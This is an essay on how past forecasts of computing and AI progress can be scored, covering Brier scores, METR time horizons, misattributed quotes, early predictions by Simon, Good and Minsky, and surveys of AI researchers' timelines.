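# What past technology forecasts teach about predictions of AI progress

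## How technology forecasts are stated and scored

Technology forecasting means predicting when a machine or method will exist, what it will be able to do, and how widely people will adopt it. Engineers, companies and journalists have made such predictions about electronic computers since the 1940s. Researchers have made them since the 1950s about artificial intelligence (AI), meaning machines that do work that otherwise takes human thought. Many of the predicted dates have now passed, so we can check much of the record. This matters because today's forecasts of AI progress differ by years or even decades, and people who dismiss the earlier of these dates often cite past forecasts that went wrong. Whether past errors justify trusting new forecasts less depends partly on the reference class, which is the set of past cases chosen for comparison, and partly on whether the old forecasts are read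 correctly and scored fairly.

### What a forecast has to name

A forecast must name an event and a date before anyone can score it. A capability forecast predicts that a machine will become able to do something. For example, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) extends a measured trend to predict that within five years AI systems could automate many software tasks that take a person a month. That prediction does not cover whether any company will hand such work over to AI. An adoption forecast predicts when, how widely or in what form people will use a technology. IBM made one in the 1950s when it expected to sell 50 units of its Model 650 computer. It went on to produce nearly 2,000, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM Catches Up*. IBM knew what the machine could compute but misjudged how many customers would want one at a rent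 of under $4,000 a month.

The two kinds of forecast can fail separately, so a verdict such as "the experts were wrong about computers" is of little use unless we know which kind they made. Many famous remarks are neither kind. "Computers will change everything", for example, names no observable event and no date. Even a remark that seems definite may lack a resolution, which is a ruling on whether it came true, under rules that are best fixed in advance. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, reports that the forecaster Misha Yagudin knew of at least five different ways to make "human-level AGI" precise (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work). Numerical forecasts have the same problem. A forecast of how many calculations a dollar will buy depends on how precise each calculation must be and whether a multiplication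 followed by an addition counts as one or two. Writing down these details takes a lot of time and effort, which is one reason so few old forecasts include them.

### Median dates and ranges

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years instead of naming one. Suppose someone gives a machine a 10% chance of existing by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2080. The median date is 2040, and a newspaper will probably print "expert predicts machine by 2040". If 2040 passes without the machine, the headline will look false, even though the forecaster gave that outcome a 50% chance.

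Suppose a second forecaster gave a 95% chance that the machine would exist by 2040, where the first gave 50%. If it doesn't exist at the end of 2040, the first forecaster had given that outcome a 50% chance and the second only 5%, so a reader who had trusted the two equally should now trust the first ten times as much as the second. A missed date therefore counts much more heavily against a narrow forecast than against a wide one. But a forecast that spreads the chances evenly over three centuries will rarely help anyone make a decision, even though it will seldom look foolish, so a fair score has to reward forecasters for being definite when they are right.

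### The Brier score and two simple rivals

The usual method for scoring probability forecasts comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed scoring forecasters by the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. In the version now common, the score is the average of these squared differences and ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (certain and wrong every time). A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

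The table below scores three invented forecasts, each for the next five years, along with two baselines that require no expertise. The first baseline is that nothing changes, so every new event gets a probability of 0%. The second extends the curve of past results or sales. In this example, all three curves reach the named level within five years, so every event gets 100%.

| Invented forecast | Stated probability | Outcome | Forecaster's squared gap | "Nothing changes" | "The trend continues" |
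|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program beats the best human players of a card game | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 1 | 0 |
| A program scores 90% on a translation test | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | 1 | 0 |
| One household in ten owns a cooking robot | 30% | No | 0.09 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | **0.10** | **0.67** | **0.33** |

The forecaster beats both rivals, which is more informative than the 0.10 alone. Meteorologists distinguish accuracy, which is closeness to what happened, from skill, which the WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* defines as accuracy relative to an unskilled reference forecast. The group's example of an accurate forecast with little value is a prediction of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. One common measure of skill is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the rival's. By this measure, the invented forecaster gets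 0.71 against the trend, where 0 would mean no improvement.

However, three forecasts are far too few to give a trustworthy score. Had none of the three events happened, the forecaster would have scored 0.36 and a forecast of "nothing changes" would have scored a perfect 0. Sempere describes a deeper form of the problem. In a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic each year, a forecaster who gives 0% scores slightly better in every year without a pandemic than one who gives the correct 2%. If the pandemic comes in the fiftieth year, the 0% forecaster's average score ends at 0.0200 and the other's at 0.0196, so 50 years of data barely separate the correct forecaster from one who ruled out a pandemic. Anyone who predicts that a technology will stall has the same advantage for as long as it stalls.

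How impressive a score is also depends on the alternative forecast it is compared with. Sempere cites a 2023 study, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead scored 0.07. The variables in the study change slowly, so a forecast of "nothing changes" may well have scored low too, which would make the experts' score less impressive than it looks.

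Brier made the same comparison with real data. (The 1950 formula adds up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run to 2 and are double the modern ones.) Ten rain forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and someone who knew that proportion beforehand and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, the forecasters could tell when rain was more likely, but their high probabilities were too high, a fault that recurs in other fields. When they put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained no more than half the time.

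Brier's main aim was a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but announces q, their expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Lower scores are better, and the announcement affects only the first term, which is smallest when q equals p. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% expects a score of 0.21. Announcing 100% instead raises the expected score to 0.30.

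Most computing forecasts made before the 1990s don't state a probability. Treating each one as a claim of 100% certainty would penalize people for speaking the way people ordinarily do. We can still check whether the predicted event happened, how many years early or late it was, and whether either simple alternative forecast would have done better.

### Benchmarks and the time horizon

Forecasts of AI capabilities increasingly refer to a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. A benchmark gives forecasters a specific number to predict, but it stops being informative once the best systems solve nearly all of its tasks. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, devised a measure that takes longer to reach its limit. For this measure, Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on software tasks, ran AI systems on the same tasks, and fitted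 a curve for each system showing how its chance of success falls as the human working time rises. The system's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a 50% time horizon of about 4 minutes, according to the statistical reanalysis *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

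The time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long a system can work alone, and that the tasks are tidier than most paid work because a computer can check the answers.

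A forecast stated in time horizons, such as "a horizon of one week by 2027", also needs to specify the version of the test and the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the figures shifted. The best systems then began to exceed what that set could measure reliably. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) pointed out that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still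 growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that calls for judgement. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

### Reading old predictions

People mostly encounter old forecasts in collections of blunders. *Facts and Fallacies* (1981) promised "definitive mistakes and misguided predictions", and *The Experts Speak* (1984) called itself a compendium of "authoritative misinformation". An editor who picks forecasts because they failed can fill a book whether experts err nine times in ten or one time in a hundred, so these collections don't show how often experts are wrong. Even the IBM 650 forecast is easy to find today largely because it was wrong by a factor of forty. The fact-checking site Snopes suggests that such collections sell because people find it comforting to think that the successful were merely lucky.

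Some famous forecasting blunders never happened. In the best-known example, Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943, "I think there is a world market for about five computers." Fred Shapiro, the editor of the *Yale Book of Quotations*, recounts in *Our Daily Bleg* that the earliest appearance then known was in *Facts and Fallacies*, nearly four decades after 1943. (The German magazine *Der Spiegel* had printed a related story in 1965, in which Watson put American demand at five machines at most.) IBM's explanation is that people garbled a speech that Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., gave to stockholders on 28 April 1953. The younger Watson described taking the plans for one model, the IBM 701, to some 20 possible customers in the hope of five orders, and returning with 18. If that is the origin, the "five" was a sales estimate for a single product, and the speaker was reporting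 that it had been too low.

Some early experts did expect a few computers to be enough. In 1946 Sir Charles Darwin, head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory and grandson of the naturalist, thought it very possible that one machine would meet the whole country's needs. In 1952 the computer pioneer Howard Aiken recalled that people had once expected half a dozen large machines to be enough for the United States. According to the IT History Society's summary of their study, Schnaars and Carvalho found that forecasts of computing were pessimistic in the 1940s, wildly optimistic in the 1950s and realistic from about 1958. They concluded that the Watson line gives a misleading picture of the record.

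The evidence is less clear for Ken Olsen, co-founder of the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), who is said to have told the World Future Society in 1977 that "there is no reason for any individual to have a computer in their home". O'Toole (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, traced the line's fame to *The Experts Speak*, whose editors got it from a 1982 interview with David Ahl, a former DEC employee. A 1984 magazine serial includes Ahl's recollection of a very similar remark, made instead at a DEC committee meeting that was considering his own plan for a personal computer. O'Toole (2017), in a follow-up under the same title, credits other researchers with finding citations from 1982 and in the magazine *Creative Computing*. Shapiro had found nothing from 1977, either in *Time* magazine, which is often named as the source, or anywhere else.

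In 2000, Olsen called the usual reading ridiculous, since DEC made small computers and his family used them at home. He said he had objected to a central computer running every detail of household life. Snopes accepts this and classifies the quotation as a legend. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from a businessman defending himself some two decades later, and it does not fit well with Ahl's story of the committee meeting. A remark from 1983 would be better evidence against Olsen. *Business Week* apparently quoted his prediction that the personal computer would "fall flat on its face in business", though O'Toole had seen only a search-engine snippet of the page. That was a forecast about adoption, and it was wrong. TechRadar's *There is no reason for any individual to have a computer* still chose the doubtful line about the home as a quote of the day. Early remarks about thinking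 machines have been treated similarly.

Scoring only the forecasts that have come due creates a subtler distortion. Suppose that in 1980 ten people each predicted a different year for the arrival of the same machine, at ten-year intervals from 1990 to 2080. In 2026 the machine does not exist, so four forecasts have failed and six are pending. A reviewer who counts only the four is bound to report that every forecast was wrong, because any date that passes before the event happens is a miss. If the machine appears in 2031, the forecast of 2030 will have been almost exactly right, but the review will have left it out.

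The bias can also run the other way, since a forecast of slow progress may fail long before its date. On 14 January, a METR researcher made forecasts for AI progress in 2026. About a month later, the researcher wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that those for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". Had they been too bold instead, they could not have failed until December.

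## Early forecasts of thinking machines, 1957 to 1973

Many of the first forecasts about artificial intelligence had deadlines of ten or twenty years, so we can already score them. The best known come from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs and later shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In 1957 Simon gave a talk, written with Newell, to the Operations Research Society of America, whose members used mathematics to plan things like factory schedules. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of it.

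### Four predictions for 1967

Computers had so far handled only problems that someone could state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most of an executive's decisions are not like that. Simon and Newell gave the example of drafting a sick-leave policy, which requires searching for words. They believed that heuristic programs, which use rules of thumb to find an answer without trying every possibility, would now let computers handle such problems. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of statements about programs.

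None of the four predictions had clearly come true by 1967, so a forecast of "nothing changes" would have been more accurate. The chess prediction came true after about 40 years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in 1997. Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, objected that IBM had built the machine specifically to beat Kasparov and that it would probably not have got through the qualifying rounds for the title. Chess programs have since become so much stronger than any human that the objection no longer matters.

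When the theorem prediction came true depends on which theorems count as important. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. A stricter judge could have waited until May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. The music prediction has no agreed date, because Simon and Newell didn't say which critics had to approve. On a generous reading, it was nearly true when they made it, since they mentioned in the same talk that a "competent judge" found the compositions of ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, aesthetically interesting.

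The psychology prediction failed because most psychologists never wrote their theories as programs. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in a chapter on Simon's work, quote him as regarding programs that simulate thought as psychological theories in their own right. Gobet (2001) writes in *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)* that Simon was disappointed in his last years to see neural-network models and then brain science overtake his approach.

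Some colleagues objected at once. In a 1958 letter quoted in Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019), the mathematician Richard Bellman offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. According to Simon and Newell's summary in *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), Bellman charged that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. A later reminiscence on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page is from someone who had read about the chess program behind the forecast and laughed because they knew "too much about chess".

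Simon always stood by his predictions. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. Gobet recalls him arguing that 30 years instead of ten was a small error, though the true figure was nearer 40. Simon deserves some credit for getting the direction right, since many scientists of the 1950s denied that intelligent machines were feasible. But his timing, "within ten years", would have badly misled anyone who had planned around it.

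### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often quote this as a forecast of human-level AI. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a history written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) points out that Simon went on to list jobs that people would keep. They included work on rough ground (such as operating earth-moving equipment), some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services.

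Simon's reason was comparative advantage, the economic principle that work should go to whoever is relatively better at it. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) gives the standard example of a manager who is better than the secretary at both management and secretarial work but may still do best to leave all the secretarial work to the secretary. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind.

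But the context is less of a defense of Simon than Muehlhauser suggests. As the example shows, people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines do every job better, so Simon does not withdraw his claim about what machines would be able to do anywhere in the passage. That claim was plainly wrong, since no machine in 1980 could clean a hotel room or argue a case in court. His forecast of how people and machines would divide the work was much more accurate, and Langlois thought in 2002 that it had held up remarkably well.

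### Good's moving date and Minsky's generation

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, forecast something larger. His "ultraintelligent machine" would far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and an "explosion" of progress would follow. Muehlhauser collected the dates Good gave:

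| Year of forecast | What Good forecast | Date given | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain, if anyone builds one within a century | About 1979 (range 1972 to 1989) | 20 |
| 1962 | Machines that tackle the hardest problems of science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not by 2000 | 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994 (range 1984 to 2004) | 24 |

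The 1970 forecast came eight years after the 1962 forecast and put the date sixteen years later. Three of the four forecasts put the date roughly twenty years ahead, which fits the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Researchers have since tested that claim on a database of 95 predictions.

Good (1962) explained the reasoning behind the 1978 date in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. Good inferred that the main difficulty must be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a baby would cost many times more, and one equal to the baby Newton only a little more than that. Working from the number of neurons in the human cortex, Good put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Nobody had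 yet built a machine with a lizard's intelligence, and the argument gives a reason to expect rapid progress after that point but no reason to expect reaching it by any particular year.

Good offered the date as a guess, "for what it is worth", and allowed that there might be a limit to what machines could do. In that case, he wrote, people would have to settle for machines that were fantastically useful for finding information and that could translate languages and write mostly uninspired music and poetry. This fallback described the next sixty years better than the main forecast did, although it too took far longer to come true than Good expected. By 1970, in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good was also suggesting an association to deal with the dangers of such machines.

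Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made two forecasts, one much firmer than the other. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that machines "may" surpass us in general intelligence within our lifetime. He died in 2016 without seeing it, but "may" makes the forecast almost impossible to score. In 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm. If a generation is 30 years, the deadline was 1997 and the forecast was wrong.

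### The *Life* article

Minsky probably did not make the most extreme forecast attributed to him. In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would be a genius. Minsky denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal, and said in a later interview that Darrach had made the quotation up. Bertram Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, complained that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

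A person's denial of an embarrassing remark is weak evidence by itself, as with Ken Olsen's remark about home computers, but Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust Darrach. The article misspells the name of its subject, the robot Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach also thought that Shakey, with the right equipment, could explore the moon for months without guidance, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

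Minsky later said that in 1970 he had shared the view of John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest such remark by McCarthy that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1977. But in a letter from Stanford University on 21 April 1972, McCarthy wrote that programs more intelligent than humans in every way might take five hundred years or only five, because some fundamental discoveries had yet to be made. The letter makes Minsky's account more plausible than Muehlhauser could know, though it is evidence only of what McCarthy thought.

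### The survey of 1972

*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reports a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI. Their answers give a broader view of the field's expectations than the forecasts of a few famous people. Respondents estimated when a computing system would show intelligence at the adult human level. By Muehlhauser's reading, 27% answered within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding).

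The first group's deadline passed in 1992 and the second's in 2022, and no such system existed at either date. Even if a system built since then qualifies, the largest group was right. The respondents did much better than the famous quotations suggest, although three in five expected the machine too early. But the survey is thin evidence. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that we don't know whether Michie ran the poll. Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress.

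Optimism about AI was already fading. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972), a review for Britain's Science Research Council, included a chapter on "past disappointments", and the government later ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

### Why small successes did not scale

Simon and Newell told their audience that examples of successful heuristic programs were "still very few". One program could learn to tell the letter O from A. Another found proofs in logic, a third played a fair game of checkers, and a fourth designed small electric motors. The two men expected the range of such programs to widen quickly until it matched the range of the human mind.

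The main obstacle to this was the "combinatorial explosion", which Michie called the natural enemy of the AI researcher. When a program searches for an answer, the number of sequences it has to consider multiplies with each step. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves. Looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining about 1.5 million sequences, and looking eight ahead means more than 2 trillion. A computer a thousand times faster can search only about two moves further in the same time. A method that easily solves a small puzzle can therefore be useless on a slightly larger one.

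The remedy is to know enough about a problem to avoid most of the search. Michie's best example was DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds. One compound had 14.7 million possible structures. DENDRAL used its stored knowledge of chemistry and one kind of measurement to cut these to about 1.3 million, and a second kind of measurement left only one. DENDRAL could outperform chemists with doctorates on certain classes of compound, but people had to supply its knowledge of chemistry, which was no help with other kinds of problem.

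Even an ordinary task such as understanding a sentence could require a lot of knowledge. Michie borrowed a pair of sentences from the researcher Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refused some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated revolution. Readers see at once that "they" means the councilmen in the first sentence and the women in the second. A program can do so only if it knows something about councils, protests and politics, and the list of things it needs to know has no obvious end.

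According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, some early researchers also believed that understanding the essence of great chess playing would mean reaching the core of human intellectual behaviour. By 1973 Michie could explain why this was wrong. Everyone is an expert at walking about and handling objects, having practised since infancy, so we assume these tasks are simple. Engineers could program the Apollo computer to guide a spacecraft to the moon and back because a few equations describe everything the spacecraft will meet. A trip to the tobacconist is much harder to program, since the stairs may be blocked, the door locked or the street wet.

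### Chess and Go

Deep Blue's victory confirmed this. The machine won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it could only play chess. Gobet reports that Simon was pleased to see the prediction come true but disappointed that the machine had won by brute force. Simon and Newell had been wrong about the method as well as the date, and the victory brought machines no closer to doing other tasks, such as drafting a sick-leave policy.

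Forecasts of when a computer would beat the world chess champion improved as the event approached. *ComputerChess History*, written after Kasparov beat the program Deep Thought in 1989, predicted that he would stay ahead of computers for perhaps a few more years, and he did so for eight.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake with the board game Go. Go has far more moves per turn than chess, and it is hard to write a rule for judging who is ahead, so Deep Blue's approach did not carry over. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen player, told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, told *Wired* that his guess was ten years, though he did not like to make predictions. AlphaGo, built by the company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. It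 had learned from human games and from playing against itself which moves looked promising, so it had to search far fewer of them.

In their chess forecast, Simon and Newell expected progress from a new method to continue at its early pace. Hut and Coulom seem to have based their Go forecasts on the methods they knew, before a better one was developed. Assuming that AI always takes longer than people predict would have improved the chess forecast but made both Go forecasts worse.

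### Dreyfus's criticism

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial criticism of early AI in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He argued that skilled people first notice what matters, rather than working through possibilities and discarding the bad ones. A chess master, for example, sees that one part of the board is important and only then begins to calculate. The programs of the 1960s couldn't do this, so programmers had to write rules specifying what was relevant. This is easy for a small, well-defined problem, because the programmer has already decided what is relevant. But in ordinary life relevance depends on the situation, and a rule for interpreting the situation needs further rules about when it applies.

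If this is right, success on a tidy problem is very weak evidence about untidy ones, because the programmer has done the difficult part in advance. Dreyfus compared the optimists to someone who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. He also pointed out that quick early results in games, translation and pattern recognition had each given way to stagnation. Some researchers already recognised part of the difficulty. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man*, quotes two of them as saying that people often have no idea how they recognise a pattern, although a programmer has to specify how.

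Dreyfus was right about the methods of the day. Muehlhauser judged Dreyfus's criticism largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, after initially expecting little from a philosopher who had written a dissertation on Heidegger. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call the criticism very prescient and think it might have improved the field's work if Dreyfus had been less antagonistic.

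Dreyfus sometimes overstated his case. He often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something. Muehlhauser takes him to have meant a computer programmed with the rules of the time, but a reader who took the words literally would have been misled, since AlphaGo runs on digital computers. AlphaGo avoids the central difficulty of needing a programmer who can state what matters, because its network learns from examples. Dreyfus also underrated brute force. In a closed world like chess, enough searching can replace a master's insight, and a chess program beat him in 1967. His argument gave good reason to doubt that human-level AI would arrive by 1980, but it offered no way to estimate how long a better method would take to appear.

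### Could an observer have known?

Muehlhauser imagined forecasting AI in the 1950s and 1960s without knowing the outcome. He thinks he might well have believed optimists like Simon and Minsky if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to them. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with the sceptics, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus.

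Some sceptics in this period had excellent credentials. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described function. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances from heuristic programs within ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from simulated nerve networks. He put machines smarter than people "a long way in the future". John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, admitted he was no expert on computers. When McCarthy and Minsky offered him bets about future machines in a public discussion in 1961, he asked how long he would have to wait.

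Armstrong and colleagues are less sure that anyone could have picked the right side. They compared Dreyfus's predictions with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, in which McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and a colleague expected to make a significant advance on at least one of several problems in machine intelligence in one summer. They argue that the Dartmouth forecast should, by all reasonable measures, have been more reliable because it came from the leading experts, yet it was wildly inaccurate.

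The two views conflict less than they seem to, because someone who went by reputation would have trusted the Dartmouth group, while someone who studied the programs might have noticed how little they could do. Muehlhauser concedes that hindsight may make his estimate too favorable, and that he might never have read a philosopher's report on computers at the time. The record is also incomplete, since most early AI papers don't mention the pace of progress, and researchers who expected it to be slow had less reason to write about it.

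In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps 15 years in which people and computers would work as partners, though Licklider added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

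## The claim that human-level AI is always twenty years away

People who joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away mean that forecasters in every decade have named a date about twenty years off, and that today's forecasts therefore deserve no more trust than the old ones. We can check the first claim by collecting past predictions, or by asking researchers the same question every few years and seeing whether their date moves later.

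### The 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had collected them from the literature. The predicted dates were most often 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The experts disagreed considerably, and their predictions closely resembled earlier ones that had already failed.

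The predictions in this cluster come from many different people, so it doesn't show that individual forecasters kept postponing the date, as I. J. Good did between 1962 and 1970. These people also chose to publish a date, which people who expect slow progress are less likely to do. Polls, which also reach researchers who would never volunteer a date, have tended to give later dates. In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, nearly three-quarters of the answers were more than 20 years ahead, yet the database apparently counts the whole survey as a single prediction. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of experts from 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, some three decades or more ahead, and a 90% chance by 2075.

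Ninety-five predictions are also a small share of the total. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions of varying quality as of 2018, and mentions 19 surveys since 1972.

The best-known result of the 2012 paper was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which suggested that working in AI gave people no insight into its timing. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to mistakes in building and interpreting a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The paper is therefore no longer evidence that experts predict no better than other people, though the correction does not show that they predict better. The mistakes do not affect the overall cluster at 15 to 25 years, which does not depend on who counts as an expert. Nine years later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*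 (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, still repeated the faulty comparison as part of its case that AI forecasters have an "underwhelming track record".

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", which the writer Kevin Kelly described in 2007, and found no support for it. According to this theory, people predict that AI will arrive towards the end of their own lives. Marvin Minsky's remark at 33 that machines might surpass us "within our lifetime" would be an example. If the theory were right, a forecaster of 30 would typically name a date some 50 years away, and one of 60 a date about 20 years away. The theory is also hard to reconcile with the joke about twenty years, which implies that young and old forecasters give the same answer.

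### When "twenty years" is a reasonable answer

A forecaster who says "twenty years" every year may be reasoning correctly. Suppose human-level AI depends on a single discovery, and each year brings a 3.4% chance of making it. The chance of going 20 years without the discovery is 0.966^20, or about 50%, so the median date is 20 years away. If nobody has made the discovery ten years later, the same calculation gives 20 years again. John McCarthy described roughly this situation in a 1972 letter, where he explained that some fundamental discoveries were still missing.

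Such a forecaster can still be wrong. If the annual chance is 3.4%, the chance of going 60 years without the discovery is only one in eight. The 60 years without it therefore suggest that the early forecasters put the annual chance too high. But one-in-eight events are not rare, so this evidence is weaker than the phrase "sixty years of failed predictions" implies.

Under this model, if researchers are learning nothing about how close the goal is, their median predicted date for human-level AI should slip by about one year each year. If they are learning that it is closer than they thought, the date should slip more slowly, stay the same or move earlier.

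### Four surveys of AI researchers

The best data on this claim come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has since 2016 surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When forecasting HLMI, respondents are to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

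AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the project has kept its survey questions almost identical so that answers can be compared over time. Other polls are harder to compare with these surveys. AI Impacts notes that a 2019 follow-up by another team changed the definition of HLMI, and Müller and Bostrom had asked about an easier standard, a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person.

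*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace 2022) gives the medians for 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts ran its most recent survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2024 median is from Portfolio.hu, a Hungarian financial news site that covered the results. The last column of the table shows the date researchers would have given if their horizon had stayed at 45 years.

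| Asked in | Respondents | Median date for HLMI | Years ahead | Date at a constant 45 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2067 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2068 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2069 |

(In its account of the 2023 survey, AI Impacts gives the 2022 median as 2060.)

In 2016 this group predicted human-level AI in 45 years, and by 2024 it predicted 18. Its horizon shrank by 27 years in eight years, so the joke does not describe this group. Someone who saw only the 2024 survey might think it confirmed the joke, since 18 years falls within Armstrong and Sotala's cluster.

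Most of the change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Those releases are the obvious explanation, although the surveys included no question about why people held their views. A forecaster who learns only that human-level AI has still not arrived should move the median date later, because some of the years in which it might have arrived have passed. The researchers' median date moved 19 years earlier instead, so they apparently saw more progress than they had expected. This does not show that 2042 is a good forecast, since they could have been too pessimistic in 2016 or too impressed by chatbots in 2023.

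### Who answers

A different explanation is that the surveys reached different people. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 17% responded. In 2023 it contacted researchers who had published at six venues and offered each participant $50. Of the roughly 18,500 people whose addresses worked, 15% answered at least one question. The largest jump in the median therefore coincided with a change in the sample. However, the 2024 survey drew on the same six venues as in 2023, and the median date still moved five years earlier.

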